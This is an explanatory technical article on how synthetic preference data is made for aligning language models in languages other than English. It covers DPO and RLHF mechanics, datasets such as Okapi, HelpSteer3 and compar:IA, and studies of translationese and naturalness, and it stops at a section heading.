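# Quality and Bias of Synthetic Preference Data for Aligning Language Models in Languages Other Than English

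## What is synthetic preference data, and how is it made for languages other than English?

Developers use preference data to teach a language model which of two answers people would prefer. Each item, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". This training comes late, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions from worked examples. The pairs are synthetic when the responses, the labels or both come from models or machine translation rather than from people.

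Most of the world's languages have hardly any preference pairs that are not synthetic. A developer who wants to align a model in Turkish, Bengali or Danish therefore usually starts from English material, or from models whose training data, and especially alignment data, is mostly English. Even widely spoken languages have a small share of the training data. French made up 0.16% of the training text of Llama 2, a widely used model from Meta, according to the technical report cited in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). Preference pairs from such sources can carry traces of English, of the translation system, and of the models that wrote and judged the responses, and training passes those traces on to the aligned model.

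### How preference pairs train a model

Preference training became common after OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method. Labellers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it further. On OpenAI's test prompts, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

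Nearly every later method has the same parts. A model called the generator writes candidate responses to a prompt. A person, a judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) or a reward model (a model trained on preferences to give a response a single score) then labels the responses. The model being trained is called the policy, and training on the labels changes how likely it is to write one kind of response or another.

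To connect scores with labels, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose that a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some hidden quality score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of the label.

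Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic method, the policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

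Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. Under the drift penalty, the best policy for a given reward is the starting model with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes the response than the starting model does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. When one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that training can minimise directly on each pair:

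$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected response, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model.

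Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the two log-ratios are +2 and −1. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the two models were identical.

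Now suppose the label on this pair is wrong, so the two responses trade places. The margin becomes −0.3 and the loss about 0.854. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair has more weight in the training update the more badly the policy misorders it relative to its label. In this example the weight is 0.43 with the correct label and 0.57 with the wrong one. A policy that already has the right preference is therefore changed more by the mislabelled pair than by the correctly labelled one.

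The loss also has no term for why the labeller preferred a response, which causes many of the problems that can arise with synthetic pairs. For example, if the chosen responses in a German set are mostly original German and the rejected ones mostly translations, the policy can lower its loss by avoiding the features that mark a translation, even if the chosen responses are no more helpful.

The source of the candidate responses also matters. Data is on-policy when the responses are sampled from the policy, the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with candidates sampled from the reference model, but note that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. The policy then learns from responses it might never have generated. When the model that generated a public dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model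 on the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch.

Researchers usually measure whether this training helped by reporting a win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a person, or more often a judge model, prefers one model's response to another's. Because of ties, a model can be ahead of its rival with a win rate below 50%, as when it wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 15.

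### Four ways to obtain pairs in another language

A developer might want a German preference pair for an everyday English request such as "Write a short note to my landlord. The heating has been out for three days." There are four basic ways to make one, and errors can enter through the prompt, the candidate responses, the label, or the way the two candidates are paired.

The cheapest option is to translate a finished English pair whole. Developers have done this with UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, two synthetic English sets whose Arabic, Chinese and Japanese versions serve as baselines for Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*. Say that the chosen English response begins "Hi Mark, just a heads-up that the heating has been out since Monday", and that the rejected one is a stiff formal letter. A weak translation system may turn "heads-up" into *Kopf hoch*, which means "chin up". That is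 a plain error in the candidate. A better system avoids it and may still leave translationese, the systematic traces of the source language and of translating that set translated text apart from native text. (Researchers who want to study those traces on their own can produce them on purpose by back-translation, turning a German text into English and then into German again.)

The label can be wrong even when the translation is faultless, because it was copied from the English data without anyone checking it against the German. An English reader preferred the casual note, but many German tenants would write to *Herr Vogt* and use the formal *Sie*, so a German reader might well prefer the stiff letter.

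A second option is to translate only the prompt and have one or more generators answer it in German. A mistranslated prompt can then lead to an unsuitable answer. For example, "The heating has been out" can become *die Heizung ist aus*, which means only that the heating is off, and a generator may then write a polite request to turn it on. The candidates are not translated, but an English-centred generator can still use English conventions in them. It might capitalise the first word after the comma that follows the greeting, where German continues in lower case. Such a slip harms fluency, which is how much a text reads as if a native speaker wrote it, regardless of whether it is correct or helpful.

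Using two generators makes the pairing another source of error. The label may reflect where a response came from rather than how good it is, which is confounding by source. This can happen if one generator is much better at German, or if only one of the two responses was translated, as in the dataset Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues built for *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024).

Some developers don't start from English prompts. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, wanted Chinese data without the mistranslations and translationese they expected from English sets. They took 724 subjects from China's official catalogue of undergraduate programmes and had GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 generate question types and then prompts for each. Sixty-five models answered every prompt. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so the researchers sorted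 the answers into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's. Several judges compared the five in pairs, but the final labels came from GPT-4 alone. This method avoids translating English text, but models write the prompts, the candidate answers and the labels, and some of the pairs GPT-4 judges include its own answer.

The third option is to have the policy write both candidates. The developer samples two German notes from the model in training, and a judge or reward model picks the better one. Both notes are on-policy, so the training signal concerns text that the model produces, and neither can show signs of a different author. However, the candidates share faults. If both notes wrongly capitalize the first word after the greeting, the model can't learn the correct capitalization from the pair, whichever note is preferred. The label also still depends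 on the judge, and one that learned its preferences mostly from English may choose "Hi Mark" again.

The fourth option is to ask native speakers. Native preference data consists of preferences that native speakers give on prompts written in their own language. These prompts can include questions that a translated English set is unlikely to contain. For example, a tenant in Leipzig might ask whether she can pay less rent until the heating works, because German law provides for a *Mietminderung*, a rent reduction for defects. Either people or models can write the candidate responses, and in most recent sets models do. If both responses are stilted, a native speaker can only pick the less stilted one.

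Real datasets often mix these options. One of the earliest large ones combined translated prompts with candidates from the policy itself.

### Okapi, an early attempt in 26 languages

In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed to be the first open-source models trained with RLHF in many languages. They started with 158,000 English instructions. Of these, 52,000 came from Alpaca, which used an OpenAI model to generate them from 175 human-written examples, and the team generated the other 106,000 the same way. ChatGPT then translated the instructions and their answers into 26 languages, from Russian and Chinese to Telugu and Kannada. Because models did most tasks better in English, it seemed safest to create the content in English and use other languages only for the translation step.

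For each language, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, either BLOOM or LLaMA, on the translated Alpaca examples. They then sampled four responses from that model for each of 42,000 further instructions. ChatGPT translated each instruction and its four responses into English, then ranked the translated responses from 1 to 4 for correctness, coherence and naturalness, with no ties allowed. The team trained a reward model on those rankings and used PPO to train the policy on the remaining 64,000 instructions.

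In the terms of the landlord example, the prompts were translations, the candidates were on-policy and the labels came from a judge reading translated text. ChatGPT was a better judge in English, but having it read translations was an odd choice because the ranking prompt included a question about how natural the translated responses were. Translation can turn a clumsy Bengali answer into smooth English, and the label is then a poor measure of the Bengali.

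The gains were modest. On ARC, a set of school science questions, BLOOM's average score over the 26 languages was 28.2% for the base model, 28.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on all 158,000 instructions and 30.0% with RLHF. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by having models complete short passages, the corresponding scores were 36.8%, 37.7% and 39.5%. On MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects, the RLHF model scored slightly lower than the base model, 26.9% against 27.1%. Low-resource languages, those with little digital text or annotated data to train on, gained least, with their ARC average going from 25.1% to 25.6%. Guessing among four options yields about 25%, so many of these models were barely above chance before and after.

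ChatGPT also translated Okapi's tests, and multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model's own sentences read well. Translated tests are still common. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that 56% of instances in multilingual evaluation sets are translated from English, 36% are natively written, and the rest are partly adapted.

Models without any preference training soon outperformed Okapi's. Dang and colleagues cite Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model for 23 languages, as an example, and suspect that translation artefacts in the older preference data caused the gap. They may be right, but the comparison can't confirm it because Aya 23 was also a newer model with different pretraining and instruction data, either of which could explain the result.

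Okapi's dataset has stayed in use longer than its models, and in 2026 researchers who needed comparable preference data in many languages were still using the rankings ChatGPT made for it in 2023. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses Okapi's preference comparisons, 12,000 per language for DPO and 16,000 for reward models, to prepare a model that can then adapt to a new language from as few as 100 examples.

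### How much native preference data exists

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset with eight other general-purpose preference datasets. Of those eight, only OpenAssistant includes languages other than English.

OpenAssistant is also unusual because people wrote nearly all of it. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote prompts, answered them as the assistant, and ranked one another's answers. Only 8,576 of the 161,443 messages are synthetic. The dataset covers 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate, Spanish because well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community publicised the project. A small number of very active volunteers wrote much of the text, and more than 52,000 of the 66,497 conversations contain only an opening prompt.

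Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference used a more controlled method, with paid annotators who had proven fluency in the language. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and the responses came from 17 models popular in August 2024. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale and had to mark down answers in the wrong language. Agreement in the multilingual part looks high, with a weighted kappa of 0.857 (1 would be perfect agreement), but this is partly because the team kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely.

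Larger collections have followed. The French government runs compar:IA, a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Termignon and colleagues counted more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses the decisive French votes in the July 2026 release. LMArena, the best-known site of this type, has international users, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes its latest open release. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2026) provides a broad set of human judgments of how native-like responses are.

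| Dataset | Described by | Human judgments | Languages | Responses written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Kilcher and colleagues | 461,292 quality ratings, plus rankings | 35, mostly English and Spanish | Mostly people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | Wang and colleagues | 8,063 pairs (of 40,476 in the whole set) | 13, of which Chinese 30.2% | Models |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 233,319 comparisons | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Models |
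| MENLO | Whitehouse and colleagues | 6,423 pairs | 47 language varieties | Models |
| compar:IA, July 2026 release | Zilinskas and colleagues | 137,293 decisive votes in French | French (other languages not counted here) | Models |
| LMArena, votes from April to July 2025 | *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* | 135,634 votes | 126 detected labels, English included | Models |

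Individual languages have less data than the totals suggest. MENLO averages about 137 pairs per language variety. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference contains roughly 2,400 pairs in Chinese but only about 170 in Indonesian, a language with some 200 million speakers, and none in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali or Turkish. French is now well served by comparison, but the terms of compar:IA allow responses from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, to be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training.

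Native votes are also an imperfect measure of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after controlling for length, other formatting, several features of the language, and which models had written the two answers. Bold text may help readers or merely impress them, and the votes don't show which.

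Synthetic data is appealing because it can provide far more pairs than human labelling has. Jin and colleagues produced 261,874 Chinese pairs from GPT-4's prompts alone, more than a hundred times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference offers in Chinese. The largest human-labelled Chinese set in their comparison, Huozi-RLHF, has 16,918 pairs. For a language with no annotators under contract and no government website to collect votes, synthetic pairs are often the only practical option.

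## How good are the responses that English-centred models write in other languages?

A preference pair can't correct a flaw that both responses share, so the quality of the generator's writing limits what a model can learn from the pair. The best generators of 2026 rarely answer in the wrong language, and most of their sentences in widely spoken languages are correct. But they still use wordings that native speakers would not, and some make much more basic errors in low-resource languages.

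### Four ways a response can fall short

The most basic failure is answering in the wrong language or script. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, writing *aap kaise hain* for "how are you". A model that should reply in this romanized Hindi may instead reply in English or in Hindi's native script, where the same phrase is आप कैसे हैं.

A response in faultless German can also be wrong. Suppose the tenant in Leipzig asks about a rent reduction and the model answers *Eine Mietminderung ist nur mit Zustimmung des Vermieters möglich* ("a rent reduction is possible only with the landlord's consent"). German law requires no such consent.

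Disfluent wording is a fault in the language itself. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) reports that GPT-5 translated "We all miss you" as *Vi saknar dig allihop*. The Swedish sentence is ungrammatical because *dig* is "you" for one person and *allihop* means "all together".

The hardest fault to catch is a grammatical sentence that no native speaker would choose. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) gives a Swedish example. Translated word by word, "I enjoy drawing" becomes *Jag njuter av att rita*, but the idiomatic Swedish is *Jag tycker om att rita* ("I like drawing"). *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) gives a German example, a machine-translated maths task that uses *Antworten* ("answers") where German speakers would say *Lösungen* ("solutions"), and that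 addresses an AI system with the formal *Sie*.

Software can detect when a response is in the wrong language, and a reader can check its facts against a reference work. But only a native reader, or statistics over many texts, can reveal unidiomatic wording.

### Answers in the wrong language

Researchers call the first fault language confusion. A common measure is the line-level pass rate, which Marchisio and colleagues introduced in 2024 and *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses. It is the share of responses in which every line is in the language the user wanted, so a ten-line German letter with one English line fails. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) counts wrong-language tokens, lines and whole responses separately. The same letter would be 10% wrong by lines, but a language identifier applied to the whole letter would probably classify it as German.

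Leading commercial models make few of these errors. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) measured how often Latin letters appeared in responses that should have had none. The rate was 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.67% for GPT-5-Chat, but 5.07% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model of the kind developers often use to produce synthetic data. At its error rate, nearly one preference pair in ten would contain at least one affected response, if errors in the two responses are independent.

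Models have more trouble with less standard ways of writing a language, such as romanized text. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked four models to put 142 English exchanges into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Qwen3.5-35B returned the English word for word in 19 Kannada cases, 16 Telugu cases and 3 Hindi cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to native script in 24 of its Telugu responses. GPT-5.5 produced two invalid responses across the three languages.

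Models also make mistakes when users mix languages. *OLA* (2026) describes models that start a reply to a mixed Korean and English question in the right language, then switch partway through for no apparent reason. Models can also keep too strictly to Korean, for example by rendering "challenge" as *dojeon gwaje*, a stiff word-for-word translation, when a Korean speaker would more naturally write the English word in Korean letters.

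Most wrong-language responses are easy to remove. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, ran a language identifier over all their synthetic responses and discarded the mismatches. A filter that keeps responses close in meaning to an English original would instead favour English copies over responses in the right language. Sharma and colleagues found that Qwen's unchanged copies of the English scored a perfect 1.00 on BGE-M3, a popular similarity measure, while its responses that were actually in romanized Telugu averaged only 0.67.

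### An English accent in Chinese and French

Whether models write a language as its speakers do is harder to measure. The best-known early attempt is *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (October 2024), by Guo, Conia and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *CARE*. They reasoned that unnatural writing is often invisible in a single text, so they compared whole collections. For example, one passive sentence in a Chinese essay is unremarkable, but passives throughout thousands of essays would look odd.

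They took 3,722 topics that have Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and French, and asked six open-weight models to describe each topic in each language. The native articles served as the reference. For vocabulary, they compared how often people and models used each word, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

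Here $P$ and $Q$ are the word distributions of people and of the model, $M$ is their average, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if the model uses every word exactly as often as people do.

For grammar, a parser turned each sentence into a tree that records which word depends on which. The researchers threw away the words themselves and kept only their parts of speech. Two sentences count as similar if many of their words have the same part of speech and the same kinds of neighbours in the tree. With $\bar{K}_{hh}$ as the average similarity among human sentences, $\bar{K}_{mm}$ among model sentences and $\bar{K}_{hm}$ between the two groups, the divergence is

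$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{K}_{hh} + \bar{K}_{mm} - 2\bar{K}_{hm}$$

which is large when each group resembles itself more than it resembles the other. In the scores below, lower means closer to native text. The first row compares human texts with other human texts, because two sets of native writing never match perfectly either.

| | Vocabulary: English | French | Chinese | Grammar: English | French | Chinese |
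|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 23.07 | 24.25 | 25.91 | 3.53 | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.36 | 38.35 | 41.00 | 22.19 | 24.21 | 23.33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.31 | 31.18 | 37.08 | 13.67 | 12.10 | 20.66 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 23.30 | 28.73 | 39.02 | 13.56 | 12.72 | 17.29 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 25.12 | 31.34 | 34.78 | 14.77 | 14.72 | 12.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 29.00 | 32.22 | 36.88 | 17.72 | 17.88 | 15.45 |
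| Llama-3.1 8B | 26.79 | 31.52 | 33.29 | 16.80 | 11.27 | 10.32 |

The best model's vocabulary score was within 0.2 points of the human baseline in English, 4.5 in French and 7.4 in Chinese. The grammar scores cannot be compared across languages because the parser analyses some languages in finer detail than others. But every model's grammar was far from human grammar even in English, so part of the gap must come from a general machine style rather than the influence of English.

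The evidence that Llama-3.1's Chinese has an English accent comes from specific grammatical patterns. For example, the sequence of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in 他被释放 ("he was released"), appeared 56 times per 40,000 sequences in Llama-3.1's Chinese, compared with 10 in native Chinese and 175 in native English.

Guo and colleagues then tried to remove the accent with DPO. They started from Chinese essay prompts and questions with answers written in Chinese, and used each original answer as the chosen response. To produce the rejected response, a model paraphrased the original or back-translated it through English. They dropped pairs whose two versions shared too many words, or too few, since in the latter case the meaning had probably changed. Back-translation worked slightly better than paraphrasing, and the published scores come from it.

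Grammar improved more than vocabulary. On question answering, when Llama-3.1 generated the rejected responses, the grammar divergence fell from 12.19 to 9.44 for Llama-3.1 and from 12.25 to 10.78 for Qwen2. Llama-3.1's vocabulary score barely changed on question answering (28.05 to 28.01) and got slightly worse on essays (34.89 to 35.06). The training did no visible harm, as scores on a Chinese exam benchmark rose by less than half a point.

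It isn't clear that readers would notice the improvement. The team tried to collect human ratings, but the annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts. Also, the chosen answer in each pair always came from a person and the rejected one from a machine, so the policy may have learned some differences between human and machine writing that had nothing to do with English.

### How natural are newer models?

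All six of those models are now old, and none had more than 12 billion parameters. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested two somewhat later and stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a classifier to distinguish speeches that members of the European Parliament gave in their own language from speeches that humans had translated from English. It was right more than 99% of the time in German, Spanish and Greek. They then had the models continue speeches directly in each language, and counted how many of the continuations were classified as translations.

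In German, the figure was 60.2% for Gemini and 37.6% for Llama, and in Spanish it was 56.6% and 34.7%. The test also classified some of the models' English as translated, which again suggests a general machine style. When the team repeated the test on a cleaner set of speeches from confirmed native speakers, the effect nearly disappeared in English but remained in German.

Human readers were less suspicious than the classifier. A German speaker on the team flagged 37.5% of Llama's sentences as translated and none of Gemini's. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the readers saw single sentences from a set of 60 per language, while the classifier had passages of about 2,000 tokens. The words the classifier relied on fit this explanation. The models mostly avoided *äußerst* ("extremely"), a mark of translated German, but their use of *auch* ("also"), a mark of native German,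 was closer to that of translators, and a reader is unlikely to notice a missing *auch* in a single sentence.

Kunz and colleagues tested GPT-5's Swedish on 600 lines of English film dialogue that OPUS-MT, a small translation system, had translated unidiomatically. One native speaker wrote a better translation of each line, and a second compared it with GPT-5's. The second speaker judged GPT-5's translation equally good in about 40% of cases, better in 6%, and worse in roughly half. This is a hard test because it includes only lines that a weaker system had translated poorly.

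Some of GPT-5's failures are accurate translations that sound wrong in Swedish. For a house that has "good bones", OPUS-MT wrote *Den har bra ben*, a literal translation that loses the meaning. GPT-5 wrote *Den har bra grundförutsättningar* ("it has good basic prerequisites"), which is correct but rather bureaucratic. A Swede might say *Den har bra stomme* ("it has a good frame"). GPT-5 translated "Why don't you go get some sleep?" as *Varför går du inte och sover lite?*, which is faithful but sounds like a question about the person's reasons instead of a kind suggestion.

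Sharma and colleagues tested the most recent models in any of these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in romanized Indian languages. Native speakers gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.73 points out of 12 and Opus 4.8 an average of 9.30. Naturalness accounted for 0.44 points of the difference and register for 0.21. The two models' automatic similarity scores differed by 0.004. The exact figures are not very reliable, since only one person rated each language and the researchers picked many of the 72 responses because something looked wrong with them. But GPT-5.5's score is high for a sample chosen that way.

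All the Swedish and Indian results concern translation, which may make models look worse than they are when they write freely. Kunz and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested whether smaller models assigned a higher probability to the human wording or to OPUS-MT's. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model favoured the human wording in 58% of pairs when given only the Swedish, and in 49% when the prompt also contained the English sentence and asked for a translation. A model that answers a Swedish prompt directly has no English source sentence to influence its wording.

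### What translated training data does to a model's Swedish

Generators and policies have usually been instruction-tuned before candidates are sampled from them, and outside English the instructions are often machine translations. Kunz measured the effects of this tuning, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. AI Sweden had trained the model further on Scandinavian text, then tuned it on instructions that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish. A second model, with 135 million parameters, went through a similar process with translations by a Gemma model.

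The method uses pairs of Swedish sentences, one good and one worse. For a sentence of $N$ tokens, the model's perplexity is

$$\text{ppl}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

so a lower value means that the model finds the sentence more likely. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the better sentence has the lower perplexity, and guessing gives 50%.

| Better sentence against worse | 8B, before tuning | 8B, after | 135M, before | 135M, after |
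|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact against scrambled or missing words | 98.6 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| Right word against a learner's wrong word | 90.2 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 80.6 |
| Real idiom against an altered one | 94.1 | 88.9 | 81.8 | 68.4 |
| Idiomatic Swedish against translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 50.0 |

Grammar was almost unaffected, but the preference for idiomatic Swedish over translationese fell from 110 of 134 pairs to 80 in the larger model and to chance in the smaller one. That preference had also been the slowest thing to learn. Llama 3 had over 95% of its eventual grammar score before any Scandinavian training, but it took more than a quarter of the training to reach the same share of its eventual score for idiomatic wording.

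The drop came early in the tuning, so using less translated data may not help much. The translations didn't look especially bad, either. Kunz had told Gemma to write as naturally as possible, and a check of 20 translated conversations found little obvious translationese.

However, the experiment didn't compare either model with a version tuned on instructions written by Swedes, so it can't separate the effect of translation from that of instruction tuning itself. Kunz points out that instruction data is formal and technical, which could by itself push a model away from conversational Swedish. The test also measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, which is less informative about what the model will write. Evidence from Norwegian does support the argument, as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) found a measurable loss of fluency in the finished model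 after even a little translated data.

### Better prompts, similar responses

Developers can change the prompts a model answers when the model's own habits are hard to change. *The Art of Asking* took this approach. It translated 10,000 English user prompts into each of 12 European languages and had Gemma 3 27B rewrite them in three ways: to sound natural, to fit the local culture, and to be more difficult. The same model then answered the prompts. In one Spanish example, a question about having *un trabajo permanente*, a literal translation of "permanent job", became one about *un trabajo fijo*, the usual Spanish term.

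Small changes to the prompts led to quite different responses, but measured quality barely changed. The naturalness rewrite changed about a quarter of the characters in a prompt and nearly two-thirds of those in the response. On a five-step scale, responses to plain translated prompts averaged 4.78, and responses to the three kinds of rewritten prompt averaged 4.81, 4.82 and 4.83. The naturalness rewrite did not lower the responses' perplexity either (2.46 before, 2.48 after). These measures were unlikely to show a gain, because the scores started near the top of the scale, Gemma graded its own responses, and the perplexities came from Gemma's own base model.

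A difference did appear when the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student model on the responses. The table gives this student's win rate on creative writing prompts, as decided by a judge model, against a student trained on plain translated prompts. It also gives Gemma's score for translating into each language, as a rough guide to how well Gemma knows it.

| Language | Gemma's translation score (of 100) | Win rate: natural prompts | Win rate: half cultural, half difficult |
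|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92.8 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| German | 92.4 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Czech | 91.8 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| Slovak | 91.6 | 67.5 | 62.3 |
| Croatian | 90.1 | 59.7 | 64.9 |
| Ukrainian | 88.8 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Hungarian | 88.6 | 62.3 | 68.2 |
| Greek | 85.5 | 62.6 | 56.8 (not significant) |
| Lithuanian | 82.4 | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| Latvian | 77.6 | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| Basque | 63.3 | 68.6 | 67.7 |
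| Welsh | 62.3 | 60.7 | 66.8 |

The student improved in every language, and about as much in Basque as in Spanish, but these gains are relative, so its Basque may still be poor. Oddly, when the judge assessed naturalness, the student trained on prompts rewritten to sound natural won only 57.1% of comparisons, while the one trained on prompts rewritten to be difficult won 69.3%. The difficult prompts drew responses more than twice as long, and the judge may have favoured the more elaborate writing that the student learned from them. Human raters favoured the mixed version over the baseline in German and Spanish, on 80 prompts, and their most frequent complaints about the baseline were grammar and fluency. The other ten languages had no human ratings.

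### Resources, size and the remaining gap

Correctness falls steeply as a language's resources shrink. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026), models translated English passages through other languages and back, and a judge model scored how much of the meaning survived. Strong open-weight models scored above 88 out of 100 on sequences of high-resource languages and below 50 on sequences of low-resource ones. By convention, a translation that scores under 80 needs a human reviewer. The test doesn't measure naturalness, because translating back into English can hide stilted wording, as it could in Okapi's rankings.

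Valentini and colleagues' classifier labelled less of the models' Greek and Pashto as translation than of their German and Spanish, although Pashto has very few digital resources. One explanation they offer is that the models learned from the large amount of German and Spanish on the web that was translated from English. The result doesn't show that the Pashto was good, because a text can be clumsy without resembling a human translation, and the classifier was right only 87.5% of the time for Pashto.

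Larger models are more accurate on facts. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) found that accuracy on Swedish people and events rose steadily with size, though the same model often gave different answers in Swedish and in English. Size helps less with idiom. Kunz and colleagues found that the preference for human-written Swedish over OPUS-MT's translations rose from 47% in the 270-million-parameter base version of Gemma 3 to 55% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

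Newer models don't always write more naturally either. Guo and colleagues describe a consistent improvement from one version to the next, and their figures show this for Qwen and Llama. But Mistral-Nemo, which was both newer and larger than Mistral-v0.3, did worse in English and French on both measures. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Skorobogat and colleagues compared three models with their "thinking" variants, which were far better at translated competition maths but often did no better in LMArena users' votes. This is weak evidence because it covers only six models, but it makes sense, since the variants did nearly all their reasoning in English.

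GPT-5's Swedish is much better than OPUS-MT's, with the largest improvements in word choice and in avoiding omitted words, so the gap in naturalness is closing. It appears to be closing more slowly than the gap in correctness, though the studies each use a different test.

Guo and colleagues argue that developers should get models to basic competence in low-resource languages before working on naturalness. The Indian ratings give this some support, since Qwen3.5-35B averaged 8.28 points out of 12 in romanized Hindi but 2.86 in Kannada. A label comparing two of that model's Kannada responses may only separate a usable response from an English copy or a string of repeated words. Two Swedish responses from GPT-5 will usually both be readable, so the labeller has to know which one sounds more natural in Swedish.

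## What happens to a preference pair when it is translated?

Developers still translate complete English preference pairs and keep the English labels. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which presents a family of Hebrew and English models, translated 150,000 DPO examples into Hebrew with its own 24-billion-parameter base model, then trained on equal parts English and Hebrew.

When the same system translates both responses, they contain much the same translationese, so it indicates little about which one is preferred, and the policy gains little by avoiding it. The responses can still differ in translation quality, because a chatty response full of idioms offers more opportunities for error than a plain one.

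The preference label still reflects a comparison of the two English responses. Whether it also holds for the translations depends on what made the chosen response better.

### Which labels survive?

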